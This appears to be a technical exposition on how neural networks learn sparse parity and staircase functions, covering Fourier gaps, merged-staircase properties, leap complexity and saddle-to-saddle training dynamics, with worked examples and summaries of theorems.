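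The product network is easier to analyse partly because its blocks already separate the hidden positions from each other, which an ordinary network's structure does not do. The calculation also uses exact average gradients. For online SGD with any batch size, Barak and colleagues prove that the product network succeeds in about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps, given specially chosen learning rates. With n = 300 and k = 3, this is about 10 billion steps, although only a million hidden sets fit the block structure. The bound is polynomial in n for fixed k, but it is much larger than the number of sets an exhaustive search would have to try.

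The theorem for ReLU networks requires batches of order nᵏ. For n = 30 and k = 4, that is 810,000 examples, ignoring constants, while the networks in the experiments learned with batches of 1 to 1,024. The theorem also requires starting weights of +1 or −1, but the experiments also worked with uniform and Gaussian starting weights. Extending the proof to these weights would require showing that a threshold function with random weights has large enough coefficients on the monomials of k − 1 bits, and mathematicians have few tools for proving such lower bounds.

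Barak and colleagues checked some of these cases numerically. For n = 15, they computed exact gradients over all 32,768 inputs and often found Fourier gaps comparable to the majority function's. With a single sine-shaped unit, the gap started smaller than the majority function's but grew during training, which their theory doesn't explain. The Fourier gap is therefore a well-supported explanation of what ordinary networks do, but Barak and colleagues proved it only under restricted conditions.

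Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reports that Kou and colleagues (2024) studied a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. They showed that two-layer networks trained this way can learn k-bit parities with a number of examples that matches the SQ bound. Paren also reports that Merrill and colleagues (2023) saw the same sudden drops in error and attributed them to rapid growth of the weights in a small group of hidden units. This explanation fits the self-reinforcing growth in the product network.

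### Width and luck

The Fourier gap also suggests when adding hidden units should help. As Paren describes it, Edelman and colleagues (2023) recast the SQ bound as a trade-off between data, width, computing time and luck. Luck matters because some random starting weights happen to favour the hidden positions. A wide network draws many sets of starting weights, so at least a few of its units are more likely to start well.

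Extra width did little in the experiments of Barak and colleagues. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, where they argue that the effect of width depends on how different the hidden units are from each other. They define the effective width R as the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden units. A thousand nearly identical units have an effective width close to 1.

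For fixed k, Singh and colleagues find that a parity first becomes detectable in the gradient when

N × R ≈ n^(k−1)

where N is the number of fresh examples behind each gradient estimate. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, and it applies to learners whose hidden layer can't change while the measured gradient is zero. With n = 100 and k = 3, the right-hand side is 10,000. A network with an effective width of 100 would then need about 100 examples per estimate, and one with an effective width of 10 would need about 1,000.

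To show that a network can reach this limit, they connect each hidden unit to a small pool of input positions instead of all of them. A unit that reads s positions receives a signal of size about s^(−(k−1)/2) if its pool contains the right k − 1 hidden positions. If n = 100 and k = 3, reducing the pools from 100 positions to 10 raises the signal from about 1/100 to 1/10. But most pools of 10 don't contain both of the right positions, so the network needs roughly 100 times as many units to cover every possible pair. The two-layer networks of Barak and colleagues connect every unit to every input, which may be one reason they gained so little from extra width.

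### Whether the half-learned features are useful

Growing weights show that training is moving toward a solution, but the network may not have learned anything useful about the rule yet. One way to find out is to stop training during the plateau, freeze the hidden units, and fit the best output weights. If the network then predicts well, the hidden units had already learned something useful that the loss didn't reflect.

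Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, prove that this fails completely if training stops early enough. Their inputs are Gaussian random numbers instead of bits, and the target is a product of k of them. A two-layer network trains on one fresh example per step, first changing only the hidden layer and then only the output layer. The hidden layer needs about n^(k−1) steps to find the k relevant inputs, up to logarithmic factors. (For a sum of several products, the time depends on how many new variables the network must find at once.)

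The theorem covers the first part of this search, a share of the total that shrinks slowly, like one over a power of log n. During this time no weight moves by more than a small fraction of its starting size. Even with the best possible output weights, the remaining squared loss is at least

1 − log(n)/nᵏ

compared with a loss of 1 for an output of zero. For n = 100 and k = 3 this would be 0.999995, although the proof holds only for sufficiently large n. The network can have at most on the order of log n hidden units. Some such limit is essential, because a network with enough random hidden units could fit the target before any training of the hidden layer.

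*Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) proves what looks like the opposite. The network again has two layers and Gaussian inputs, but it uses the ReLU or a close variant. The target is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction in the input space. At a certain point during the plateau, the loss is still close to its initial value of about 1. Yet fitting new output weights at that point gives a squared error more than 0.399 lower than fitting them at the start would have. The size limits on the new output weights are the same both times, so the improvement comes from the hidden units.

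The choice of target doesn't explain the disagreement. Both theorems cover the cubic z³ − 3z of a single input variable, up to a constant factor. They differ in how the network trains and when it stops:

| | Abbe and colleagues | Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| When training stops | early in the search | later, but before the loss falls |
| Hidden units | at most about log n | very many, possibly more than n |
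| Gradients | one random example per step | exact averages |
| Starting weights | hidden layer of normal size, tiny output layer | all weights tiny |
| Layers trained | hidden layer first | both together |

The number of hidden units matters because Kumar's proof needs a network wide enough that some hidden units happen to start in favourable regions. These units then pick up the target's directions. The tiny starting weights matter because hidden units can turn toward the right directions while their output remains close to zero, which keeps the loss near 1 even though the hidden units already contain useful information. In the setting of Abbe and colleagues, by contrast, the hidden units have barely moved from their random starting values, so there is nothing for new output weights to use.

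The two results are compatible because the hidden units may be useless early in a plateau and quite informative later in it. However, the conditions in Kumar's theorem are far from ordinary practice. The starting weights may have to be exponentially small, and the theorem gives no practical estimate of the number of examples. It also guarantees only a tiny later fall in the loss, about 4 parts in 100 million for the single cubic.

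Kumar's theorem for ReLU networks doesn't cover products of several variables, such as sparse parities. Kumar simulated one product, SiLU(x₁)·x₂, where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Within 200 updates, the error after refitting fell from 0.829 to 0.455 while the training loss stayed near 1. But SiLU(x₁) has a positive average, so this target correlates with x₂ on its own. A parity has no such easier part, so the simulation is weak evidence about how well refitting would work on one. The theorem of Abbe and colleagues covers pure products, but only for Gaussian inputs and the early part of the plateau. It is still an open question how useful the hidden units are late in the plateau of a sparse parity.

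A plateau can also occur for reasons that have little to do with finding a hidden rule. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) studies Muon, a training method that rescales each update so that the steps don't shrink as the gradient does. For an idealised, infinitely wide ReLU network, the paper proves that the directions to which the output is most sensitive come to match the target's directions exactly while the loss stays within 1% of its initial value. In experiments with finite networks, the loss jumped up and down for thousands of steps with little or no average improvement, while the match with the target's directions was already good or still improving. These plateaus come from the fixed step size, which puts a floor under the loss. Ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size has no such floor on the simplest versions of the same problems.

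### Which measures need the answer in advance

Researchers can see hidden progress on sparse parity partly because they chose the hidden set themselves. They have fewer ways to detect such progress when they train a network on an unknown rule.

| Measure | Used by | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights on the hidden positions | Barak and colleagues | the hidden set |
| Fourier gap in the current gradient | Barak and colleagues | the hidden set |
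| Match between the network's directions and the target's | Kumar | the target's directions |
| Largest change in any weight since the start | Barak and colleagues | the starting weights |
| Loss after fitting new output weights | Kumar | labelled examples |

The largest change in any weight is the simplest measure of progress that doesn't require knowing the hidden positions. Weights on irrelevant positions move roughly at random, while those on hidden positions drift in a consistent direction, so the largest change eventually grows faster than random movement would explain. Barak and colleagues plotted this quantity during the plateau and could clearly distinguish a network learning a parity from one trained on noise. The measure doesn't show which rule the network is learning, and they did not derive a formula for how it grows. To use it as a forecast, one would first need to know how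 large it gets in similar successful runs.

Refitting the output gives more direct information because it measures predictions. In the Muon experiments, Kumar restricted the network's hidden weights to the directions its output was most sensitive to, then fitted new output weights. This requires no knowledge of the target's directions. On the six clearest ReLU cases, the ordinary training loss late in the run was about 5 to 11 times the loss after refitting. However, refitting can miss progress. In the early plateau that Abbe and colleagues analysed, it would find almost nothing, even though training is on course to succeed.

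### In what sense the learning is gradual

These results show that a network learns a single sparse parity gradually in its weights, though usually not in its loss. The best evidence for progress in the weights is the Fourier gap, the measured growth of the weights, and the absence of runs that succeed early by luck, taken together. This progress speeds up sharply toward the end, so a measure such as w can look flat for much of the run.

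Networks do not learn a sparse parity piece by piece, because no product of only some of the hidden bits predicts the label better than chance. Finding one of these smaller products does not by itself reduce the error, even in a network that could build the parity from them. Barak and colleagues tested this with the activation σ(z) = z², for which one hidden layer can multiply two bits but not four. A network with two such layers can represent a four-bit parity as the product of two two-bit parities. If the first layer is trained alone, its average gradient is zero because neither two-bit parity correlates with the label. It can learn its part only with the second layer already in place to combine the results. When they trained both layers together on parities of up to four bits out of 30, all ten runs in each setting reached 100% accuracy within 20,000 steps.

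## The staircase property: rules that can be learned one variable at a time

A single parity gives no credit for a partial answer, but adding a few shorter monomials to it can make the whole rule far easier to learn. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues illustrated this with two rules that depend on the same four hidden bits:

parity: y = x₁x₂x₃x₄

staircase: y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The hidden bits can be any four of the n inputs, and they are numbered 1 to 4 just to keep the notation simple. The staircase is a slightly longer rule than the parity because the order of its positions also matters. With n = 100, it takes 27 bits to name the staircase and 22 to name the parity. But the CSQ dimension, a standard measure of how hard a family of rules is for CSQ learners, grows like n⁴ for the parity and like n for the staircase. Ignoring constants, that is 100 million for the parity and 100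 for the staircase when n = 100.

### How each term helps with the next

A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Take one hidden unit whose weights are close to zero, in a network whose output is also still close to zero. Under the squared loss, gradient descent changes the weight wᵢ at a rate proportional to the average of

y · xᵢ · σ′(w·x)

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Suppose σ(z) = eᶻ, which makes the algebra easy because σ′(w·x) = 1 + (w·x) + ½(w·x)² + …

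For the staircase, the average of y·x₁ is 1, so w₁ starts to grow immediately. The average of y·x₂ is zero, because x₂ never appears on its own. But the next term of the series contains w₁x₁, and the average of y·x₁x₂ is 1. So w₂ grows at the rate w₁ and starts moving only once w₁ has moved. The same reasoning applies to the other two weights.

| Weight | Monomial that provides the signal | Growth rate | Size after a short time t |
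|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | x₁ | 1 | t |
| w₂ | x₁x₂ | w₁ | t²/2 |
| w₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | w₁w₂ | t⁴/8 |
| w₄ | x₁x₂x₃x₄ | w₁w₂w₃ | t⁸/128 |

Weights on irrelevant bits get no signal and stay at zero. In the parity, as in the product network of Barak and colleagues, each weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others, so if all of them start at zero, none changes. If they start at 1/√n, a typical size for random starting weights, then for n = 100 each grows at a rate of 0.1³ = 0.001, compared with 1 for the first weight of the staircase.

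These formulas hold only early in training, but real runs follow the same order. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on the four-term staircase, using 100 input bits and batches of 150. On average over ten runs, the network learned the monomials from shortest to longest.

The staircase structure helps only if training can change the hidden weights. Linear methods, which keep a fixed set of features and fit only the output weights, gain nothing from the shorter monomials. Abbe and colleagues prove that linear methods need on the order of nᵏ examples whenever the longest monomial has k bits, whether or not the function is a staircase.

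### The 2021 definition and theorem

The original definition, from the 2021 paper by Abbe and colleagues, covers more than a single chain of monomials. A function has the staircase property if every monomial of two or more bits in its expansion contains a bit whose removal leaves another monomial in the expansion. All nonzero coefficients must also have absolute values between 1/M and M, for some number M, so that every step is large enough to detect. Several chains can branch from the same monomial, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₁x₄x₅.

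They prove that a neural network can learn any such function in time polynomial in the number of monomials, the desired accuracy, n and M. The network has to be "regular", meaning that every possible connection between two given layers exists with the same probability and the starting weights all come from the same symmetric distribution. This condition rules out specially designed networks like Abbe and Sandon's.

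Each neuron in the proof squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a bias. Squaring lets it multiply two bits, since x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 1 when both are +1 or −1. The connections are so sparse that a neuron almost never has more than two useful inputs. The algorithm trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer, and sets small weights to zero afterwards.

On x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, training proceeds as follows:

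1. A neuron connected to x₂ and a constant could learn to output x₂, but this wouldn't reduce the loss, so it stays blank. A neuron connected to x₁ and a constant learns x₁.
2. The remaining error is x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A later neuron, connected to x₂ and to the neuron that computes x₁, learns their product.
3. The remaining error is x₁x₂x₃, and a neuron that receives x₁x₂ and x₃ removes it.

The theorem guarantees polynomial running time only in a formal sense, because the explicit bound has an exponent of 172,368. For a ten-term staircase on 30 bits, with a 10% chance of failure, the theorem's formula requires layers of about 10²¹⁹ neurons.

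The network that learned the ten-term staircase but not the ten-bit monomial in their experiments was a ResNet, a common design in which each layer adds its output to its input. It had five layers of 40 neurons, and they trained it with ordinary SGD. To check that the staircase's larger size (a mean square of 10 instead of 1) did not explain the difference, they repeated the comparison with the staircase divided by √10 and a fixed set of 60,000 examples. The result was the same. It also held for seven-term staircases of biased bits, five-term staircases of Gaussian inputs and a double staircase with two branches of seven terms. In each case the network learned the simpler terms first, and where they also trained it on the longest monomial alone, it did not learn that monomial.

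Abbe and colleagues describe the unusual features of their algorithm as technical conveniences. They conjecture that ordinary ResNets trained with SGD can learn staircase functions efficiently.

### Merged staircases

The 2022 paper relaxes the definition. A function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its monomials so that each contains at most one bit that hasn't appeared in an earlier monomial. A monomial's other bits can come from several earlier monomials.

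| Function | 2021 property | Merged-staircase property | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | yes | yes | each monomial extends the one before it by one bit |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ | no | yes | neither x₂ nor x₃ appears alone, but x₂x₃ adds only x₃ |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | no | yes | the long monomial adds no new bit |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | no | no | x₃x₄ adds two new bits |
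| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | no | no | x₁x₂x₃ adds two new bits |

Abbe and colleagues prove that this property is "necessary and nearly sufficient" for a two-layer network, trained on fresh examples, to learn a rule from a number of examples proportional to n. The result assumes that the number of hidden bits stays fixed as n grows.

The analysis takes the limit of many hidden units, many input bits (n) and small training steps. The starting weight on any single position shrinks like 1/√n, so in the limit every weight on a hidden position starts at exactly zero. Training then follows a set of equations that does not depend on n. The network can learn a function with order n examples if and only if the loss gets arbitrarily close to zero under these equations.

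Without the merged-staircase property, they cannot. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the growth of w₂ is proportional to w₃, and the growth of w₃ is proportional to w₂. Both start at zero, so both stay there. The network learns x₁ but never x₁x₂x₃, and the loss cannot fall below 1. For finite n the starting weights are not exactly zero, so the network eventually escapes, but only after a number of examples that grows faster than n. (How much faster depends on how many new bits it has to find at once.)

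Conversely, they show that for a fixed merged-staircase set of monomials with coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the network can learn the resulting function with probability 1. The main proof uses an impractical activation function, a polynomial of degree 2⁸ᵏ, which is about 17 million for three hidden bits. An appendix extends the argument to smooth activations, with a technical caveat. For a plain staircase, any nonzero coefficients work, and the activation function only needs to be smooth enough and have nonzero derivatives at zero.

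### Symmetric functions that fail

The word "nearly" covers functions whose symmetry prevents the network from telling certain bits apart. The table's fourth function, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, seems easy to repair by adding x₃:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₃x₄

This function has the merged-staircase property. However, swapping x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ leaves it unchanged, so in the limiting equations every hidden unit keeps w₁ equal to w₃ and w₂ equal to w₄. The network must then give the same coefficient to x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₁x₄ and x₂x₃, although only x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ belong to the target. Under this constraint, the loss is lowest when all four coefficients are ½, which reduces it from 4 to 1.

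A small change to the coefficients can break the symmetry. In a simulation by Abbe and colleagues, the equations failed to learn x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ but succeeded when the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ were 0.99 and 1.01. In their 2023 paper, they also suggest giving each input position a different random learning rate to break the symmetry.

The exceptions have probability zero if coefficients are random, but the coefficients of useful functions often aren't random. A majority vote of three bits equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has the same monomials and symmetry as the function that failed in the simulation. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric functions arise naturally in applications, but also note that symmetry alone doesn't prevent learning, since x₁ + x₂ can be learned without difficulty.

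### What depth adds

Two-layer networks can learn short staircases, but the number of examples they need may rise steeply with the number of terms. The 2022 proof's bound on this number grows like e^(eᵏ) times n. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that two-layer networks need at least exponentially many examples in k, whereas the deep networks of the 2021 theorem need only polynomially many.

Deeper networks can also combine monomials with each other instead of adding one bit at a time. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) uses this to define a "hierarchical staircase". The learner starts with all the single bits. In each round it adds every monomial of the target that is a product of at most D monomials it already has, where D is a small constant. A function qualifies if this process reaches all of its monomials.

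With eight bits and D = 2, one example is a weighted sum of

- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The monomials double in length at each level, so a function of this kind on 1,024 bits reaches the product of all inputs after ten levels, while a plain staircase would need 1,024 terms. The example is not a merged staircase, because x₁x₂ adds two new bits at once.

Ren and colleagues prove that a deep network can learn such functions in polynomial time. Each layer forms all products of at most D available monomials, fits their weights one at a time, discards those with negligible weights and passes the rest on. For 1,024 bits, each layer tests about 2.1 million products instead of all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible monomials.

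They also prove that shallow networks cannot even represent these functions accurately. If the number of layers is fixed, the width is polynomial, the activations are smooth and the weights are not too large, the network's output is close to a polynomial of degree far below √n. But the target has a mean square of 1, and at least a third of that comes from monomials with √n or more bits, so the squared error is at least 1/16 for large enough n. The smoothness condition excludes the ReLU.

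The positive result depends on an artificial learner that has multiplication built into its layers and trains each weight separately. For the 1,024-bit example, the theorem's formula requires more than 10³⁴ examples per layer, before constant factors. Ren and colleagues leave ordinary training of all layers together as an open problem. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025), which analyses a three-layer network on hierarchical functions, also trains the layers separately, because gradient descent in deep networks has so far been too difficult to analyse fully.

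Their comparison also shows that the merged-staircase definition is a good guide to difficulty only when the hidden set is small. The function x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ + (the product of the first n/2 bits) satisfies the definition, since the last monomial adds no new bit. But every bit also appears on its own, so learning the single bits doesn't reveal which of them belong to the product, and the learner still has to learn a parity of n/2 unknown positions.

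### Whether natural tasks have this structure

Real tasks rarely come as sums of monomials on independent, unbiased bits. Abbe and colleagues motivate their 2021 paper with image recognition, where a network may detect doors and wheels before it detects cars, but they state that their work doesn't deal directly with real-world data. They cite experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues (2019), in which simple networks trained on several real datasets first fitted a linear rule and then gradually improved on it. One would expect this order from a staircase, although other explanations are possible.

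Their main answer is to generalise the definition to biased bits, Gaussian inputs and continuous functions, with other building blocks in place of monomials. They argue that decision trees of depth log n, which classify an input by checking a short series of bits one at a time, satisfy the extended property when each bit has a randomly chosen bias. However, they did not extend the learning theorem to these cases.

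Ren and colleagues offer examples that need no change to the input distribution. Decision trees that ask about each bit at most once are hierarchical staircases. So are addressing functions, in which some bits specify which of the other bits to return. The smallest returns x₂ if x₁ is +1 and x₃ if x₁ is −1, which gives

½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₃

A learner who always answers x₂ is already right 75% of the time. Each step gives a weaker signal in larger versions. With ten address bits, there are about a million monomials, each with a coefficient of about 0.001.

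Even the smallest addressing function is an exception to the 2022 theorem. Swapping x₂ with x₃ and reversing the sign of x₁ leaves the function unchanged. In the limiting equations, w₂ and w₃ therefore stay equal, and their effects on w₁ cancel. The network never learns to use the address bit, and half the original loss remains. The learner of Ren and colleagues avoids this problem because it tests each monomial separately. So even when a natural function has a staircase, whether it is easy to learn can depend on the training method.

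The theory shows that some compact rules can be learned in parts, but it doesn't establish how common such rules are outside mathematics. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, lists extending these exact results to the networks used in practice as an open problem.

### How suddenly each part arrives

A network learns a staircase function gradually, in parts, because learning each term lowers the loss, but progress on a single term can still look abrupt. Early in training, w₄ grows like t⁸, so doubling the elapsed time multiplies it by 256. Someone who measured only the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃x₄ would see it stay near zero and then rise steeply, even though the network had been learning the shorter terms throughout.

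But the pauses need not be long. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with 50 input bits. It learned all three hidden positions in under 5,000 steps without getting stuck on a plateau. This fits the 2022 theory. Since n does not appear in the limiting equations, any pause between terms takes up a fixed share of the run, regardless of the number of irrelevant bits.

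## Leap complexity: how long each flat stretch lasts

A network can learn a staircase function without long pauses because each monomial adds only one new bit. If a monomial adds several new bits, the network has to find them together, and the plateau before it succeeds gets longer as n grows. In 2023 Abbe and colleagues defined the leap as the largest number of new bits that a learner has to find at once when it takes the monomials in the most favourable order. They conjecture that the leap determines how long training takes.

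### Definition and worked examples

Each monomial corresponds to the set of positions it contains, so x₁x₂x₃ corresponds to {1, 2, 3}. For a function with m monomials, choose an order and call the sets S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ in that order. For each set, count the positions that do not appear in any earlier set, and note the largest count. The leap L is the smallest value this largest count can have under any order:

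L = min over orders of ( max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)| )

The expression between the bars is the set of new positions in Sᵢ, and the bars stand for its size.

| Function | Best order | New bits at each step | Leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | as written | x₁, then x₂, then x₃ | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | as written | x₁, then x₂ and x₃, then x₄ to x₇ | 4 |
| x₁ + x₂x₃x₄ | as written | x₁, then x₂, x₃ and x₄ | 3 |
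| x₁x₂…xₖ | only one monomial | all k bits | k |

In the second function, a learner that started with the longest monomial would have to find six bits at once. If it learns x₁x₂x₃ first, it already has x₂ and x₃ and needs only four more. The order doesn't help with the third function, because x₁ is not part of x₂x₃x₄. Adding the term x₂ to that function would lower its leap to 2.

The sizes of the nonzero coefficients don't affect the leap. A function has a leap of 1 exactly when it has the merged-staircase property. Ren and colleagues show that functions with a bounded leap also belong to their class of hierarchical staircases if each new monomial builds on a limited number of earlier ones.

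### The conjecture

For a function with leap L, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD reaches a small error after about

n^max(L−1, 1) steps

The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the desired error. Each step updates about n weights per hidden unit, so a network of fixed size needs about n^max(L, 2) operations in total. With n = 100, the formula gives 100 steps for a leap of 1 or 2, 10,000 for a leap of 3, a million for 4 and 100 million for 5.

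The conjecture applies to fully connected networks of polynomial size, trained on the squared loss, whose random starting weights favour no direction. The number of hidden bits must stay fixed as n grows. The conjecture also makes exceptions for some coefficients, such as those of the symmetric functions that two-layer networks fail to learn in order n steps.

### Why the wait grows with the leap

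Suppose a network has already found some of the hidden bits, and the next monomial adds L new ones. As in a parity of L bits, the weight on each new bit grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other L − 1 new weights. Bits that the network has already found do not slow this down, because their weights are no longer small. The new weights still have their starting size of about 1/√n, so the signal in each step is about

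(1/√n)^(L−1) = n^(−(L−1)/2)

Each step uses one random example, which adds noise of size about 1. Over T steps, the signal adds up to T · n^(−(L−1)/2), and the noise to only about √T. The two are equal when T = n^(L−1). For n = 100 and L = 4, the signal is 0.001 per step, and after a million steps both totals are 1,000.

When L = 1 the signal has size 1 from the start, and the minimum of n steps comes from the learning rate η instead. Noise moves each weight by about η√T over the run. This must stay below the starting size of 1/√n, or the random changes to the many irrelevant weights would drown out the useful ones. But a relevant weight reaches size 1 only if ηT is about 1. Both conditions can hold only if T is at least about n.

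As in the Fourier gap example, the signal on irrelevant weights is about n times weaker at the start, so these weights stay near their starting size.

### Moving from one saddle to the next

A saddle point is a point on the loss surface where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, like the top of a mountain pass. A network learning x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ comes close to one after it has learned x₁. If w₂ and w₃ are the weights of one hidden unit on the two missing bits, small values of these weights change the loss by about

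−c · w₂w₃

where c depends on the unit's other weights. Take c to be positive. At w₂ = w₃ = 0, changing either weight alone has no effect. Increasing both together lowers the loss, and increasing one while decreasing the other raises it.

With L new bits, the change in loss is proportional to a product of L weights. If L = 4 and every weight is 0.1, the loss falls by only 0.0001c, so the surface around the saddle is almost flat. Once the weights have grown enough to leave this region, the loss drops as the network fits the monomials it can now express. If any monomials remain, training then approaches another saddle. Abbe and colleagues call this a saddle-to-saddle dynamic. The largest leap accounts for most of the training time.

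Researchers have found the same pattern in other networks. A network with very small starting weights begins near a saddle, the point where all weights are zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how deep networks leave this saddle. They define an escape direction as a combination of weights that keeps its proportions as it grows. Along such a direction, the weights of a two-layer network grow exponentially, so halving the starting weights adds a fixed amount to the escape time. Halving them roughly doubles the escape time in a three-layer network and quadruples it in a four-layer one.

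Bantzis and colleagues also prove that along the fastest escape direction the later layers are nearly rank one, so each passes on essentially a single combination of its inputs. The network therefore begins with a simple function. They conjecture that it then visits a series of saddles of increasing complexity, but their proof covers only the first.

The whole sequence is better understood in two-layer linear networks, which have no activation function. If a new component starts at size ρ, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that training stays near each saddle for a time proportional to log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that does not grow as ρ shrinks. For deeper networks, a proof covering all of training is an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

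### An experiment with 14 hidden bits

Abbe and colleagues tested their conjecture on a function of 14 of 100 input bits:

x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

The function has a leap of 5. The network had two layers, with 300 hidden units and a smooth, S-shaped activation function. Both layers were trained at once with a constant learning rate of 0.004. The error fell in four drops, one for each monomial.

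| Monomial learned | New bits | Approximate steps | Value at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | n | 100 |
| x₁x₂⋯x₅ | 4 | n³ | 1 million |
| x₁x₂⋯x₉ | 4 | n³ | 1 million |
| x₁x₂⋯x₁₄ | 5 | n⁴ | 100 million |

These figures leave out constant factors. By this estimate, the network learns three of the four monomials in the first 2% of the run and spends nearly all the rest on one plateau. It learns the function gradually, in parts, but someone who began watching after the third drop would see a long flat stretch and then a sudden drop. Training would take far longer without the shorter monomials. The 14-bit parity alone has a leap of 14, so under the conjecture it would take about n¹³, or 10²⁶, steps.

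One value of n is not enough to establish the exponents. In other runs, Abbe and colleagues trained five-layer ResNets on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, a function with a leap of 3, using 50, 100, 200 and 400 input bits. As n increased, the plateaus became more pronounced and took up more of the training, which fits the conjecture. They also found that, on a function of eight bits with a leap of 4, the first layer picked up the hidden positions in groups.

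### Comparison with kernel methods

Abbe and colleagues compare SGD with kernel methods on three functions that all contain the same product of k hidden bits, where k is even. Kernel methods are a type of linear method, so they need at least on the order of nᵏ examples for all three.

For the parity alone, SGD needs about n^(k−1) examples. Adding the product of the first k/2 bits to the target lowers the leap to k/2, and SGD then needs only about n^(k/2−1) examples (for k of at least 4). If the target includes every step of the staircase, SGD needs about n examples.

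With n = 100 and k = 6, a kernel method needs about 10¹² examples for each function, ignoring constants. SGD needs about 10¹⁰ for the parity, 10,000 with the middle monomial and 100 for the full staircase. Abbe and colleagues compare this to a curriculum, in which easy lessons prepare a student for harder ones. Here nobody has to arrange the examples by difficulty, because the target itself contains the easier parts.

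The advantage comes from adapting the features, and methods other than neural networks can do this too. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) describes a kernel method that repeatedly fits the data and then gives more weight to the inputs that most affect its predictions. In a test with 100 inputs and slightly noisy labels, it outperformed a fully connected neural network on x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has a leap of 2.

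### What the theorems cover

Abbe and colleagues proved a restricted version of the conjecture, for Gaussian inputs. A Gaussian variable can also appear at higher powers, so the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on replace single bits. The leap then counts degrees as well as variables, so z³ − 3z has a leap of 3, the same as a product of three different variables.

| | Conjecture | Theorem |
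|---|---|---|
| Inputs | unbiased bits or Gaussian numbers | Gaussian numbers |
| Network | fully connected | two layers with a smooth activation function |
| Training | ordinary online SGD | hidden layer first, then output layer, with limits on the hidden weights |
| Target | nearly any function of a fixed number of variables | nested monomials, each with a leap of at least 2 |

"Nested" means that each monomial contains all the previous ones. For nested targets, the hidden layer provably finds all the relevant variables in about n^(L−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. The output layer can then provably fit the target if the monomials are plain products and the activation function is suitable. The same analysis produced the early-stopping result for the plateau. An appendix describes how to extend the analysis to some targets that aren't nested.

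The limits on the weights compensate for training the layers separately. While the output layer is fixed, the error does not fall when the hidden layer finds the right variables, so the weights on those variables would keep growing. The algorithm caps these weights and rescales the others. The output weights also start extremely small, which prevents the hidden units from influencing each other. Only units with a suitable combination of starting signs are sure to find every variable. For plain products, about half the units have such a combination when the target has one monomial, and about a quarter when it has two.

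The theorem gives the right total time but overestimates some of the shorter waits. Its learning rate has to be small enough for the largest leap, which slows down the earlier stages. If the largest leap is L, finding a group of ℓ variables takes about

n^((ℓ+L)/2 − 1) steps

For a leap of 4 in a function whose largest leap is 5, this is n^3.5, or 10 million steps at n = 100, compared with the million in the experiment. Abbe and colleagues can recover the faster rate by changing the learning rate during training, provided each leap is larger than the one before. They do not know why ordinary SGD seems to achieve it with a constant learning rate, or whether the saddle-to-saddle pattern holds when a large leap comes before a smaller one.

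The theorem does not cover the 14-bit experiment, which used bits instead of Gaussian numbers and trained both layers together. The experiment's first monomial also has a leap of only 1.

### Lower bounds for correlational learners

A CSQ learner also needs more queries as the leap increases. For functions of unbiased bits, Abbe and colleagues prove that a learner making T queries with tolerance τ reaches a low error with probability at most about

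C · T / (τ²n^L)

where C depends on the function but not on n. The proof gives the learner some help. At the largest leap, it reveals every bit that the learner could have found earlier. Each remaining monomial still contains at least L unknown bits, so there are on the order of n^L possibilities, and the counting argument for a single parity applies again.

For a leap of 2 or more, this matches the n^L operations in the conjecture. If the conjecture is correct, ordinary SGD is therefore about as efficient on these functions as any CSQ learner can be.

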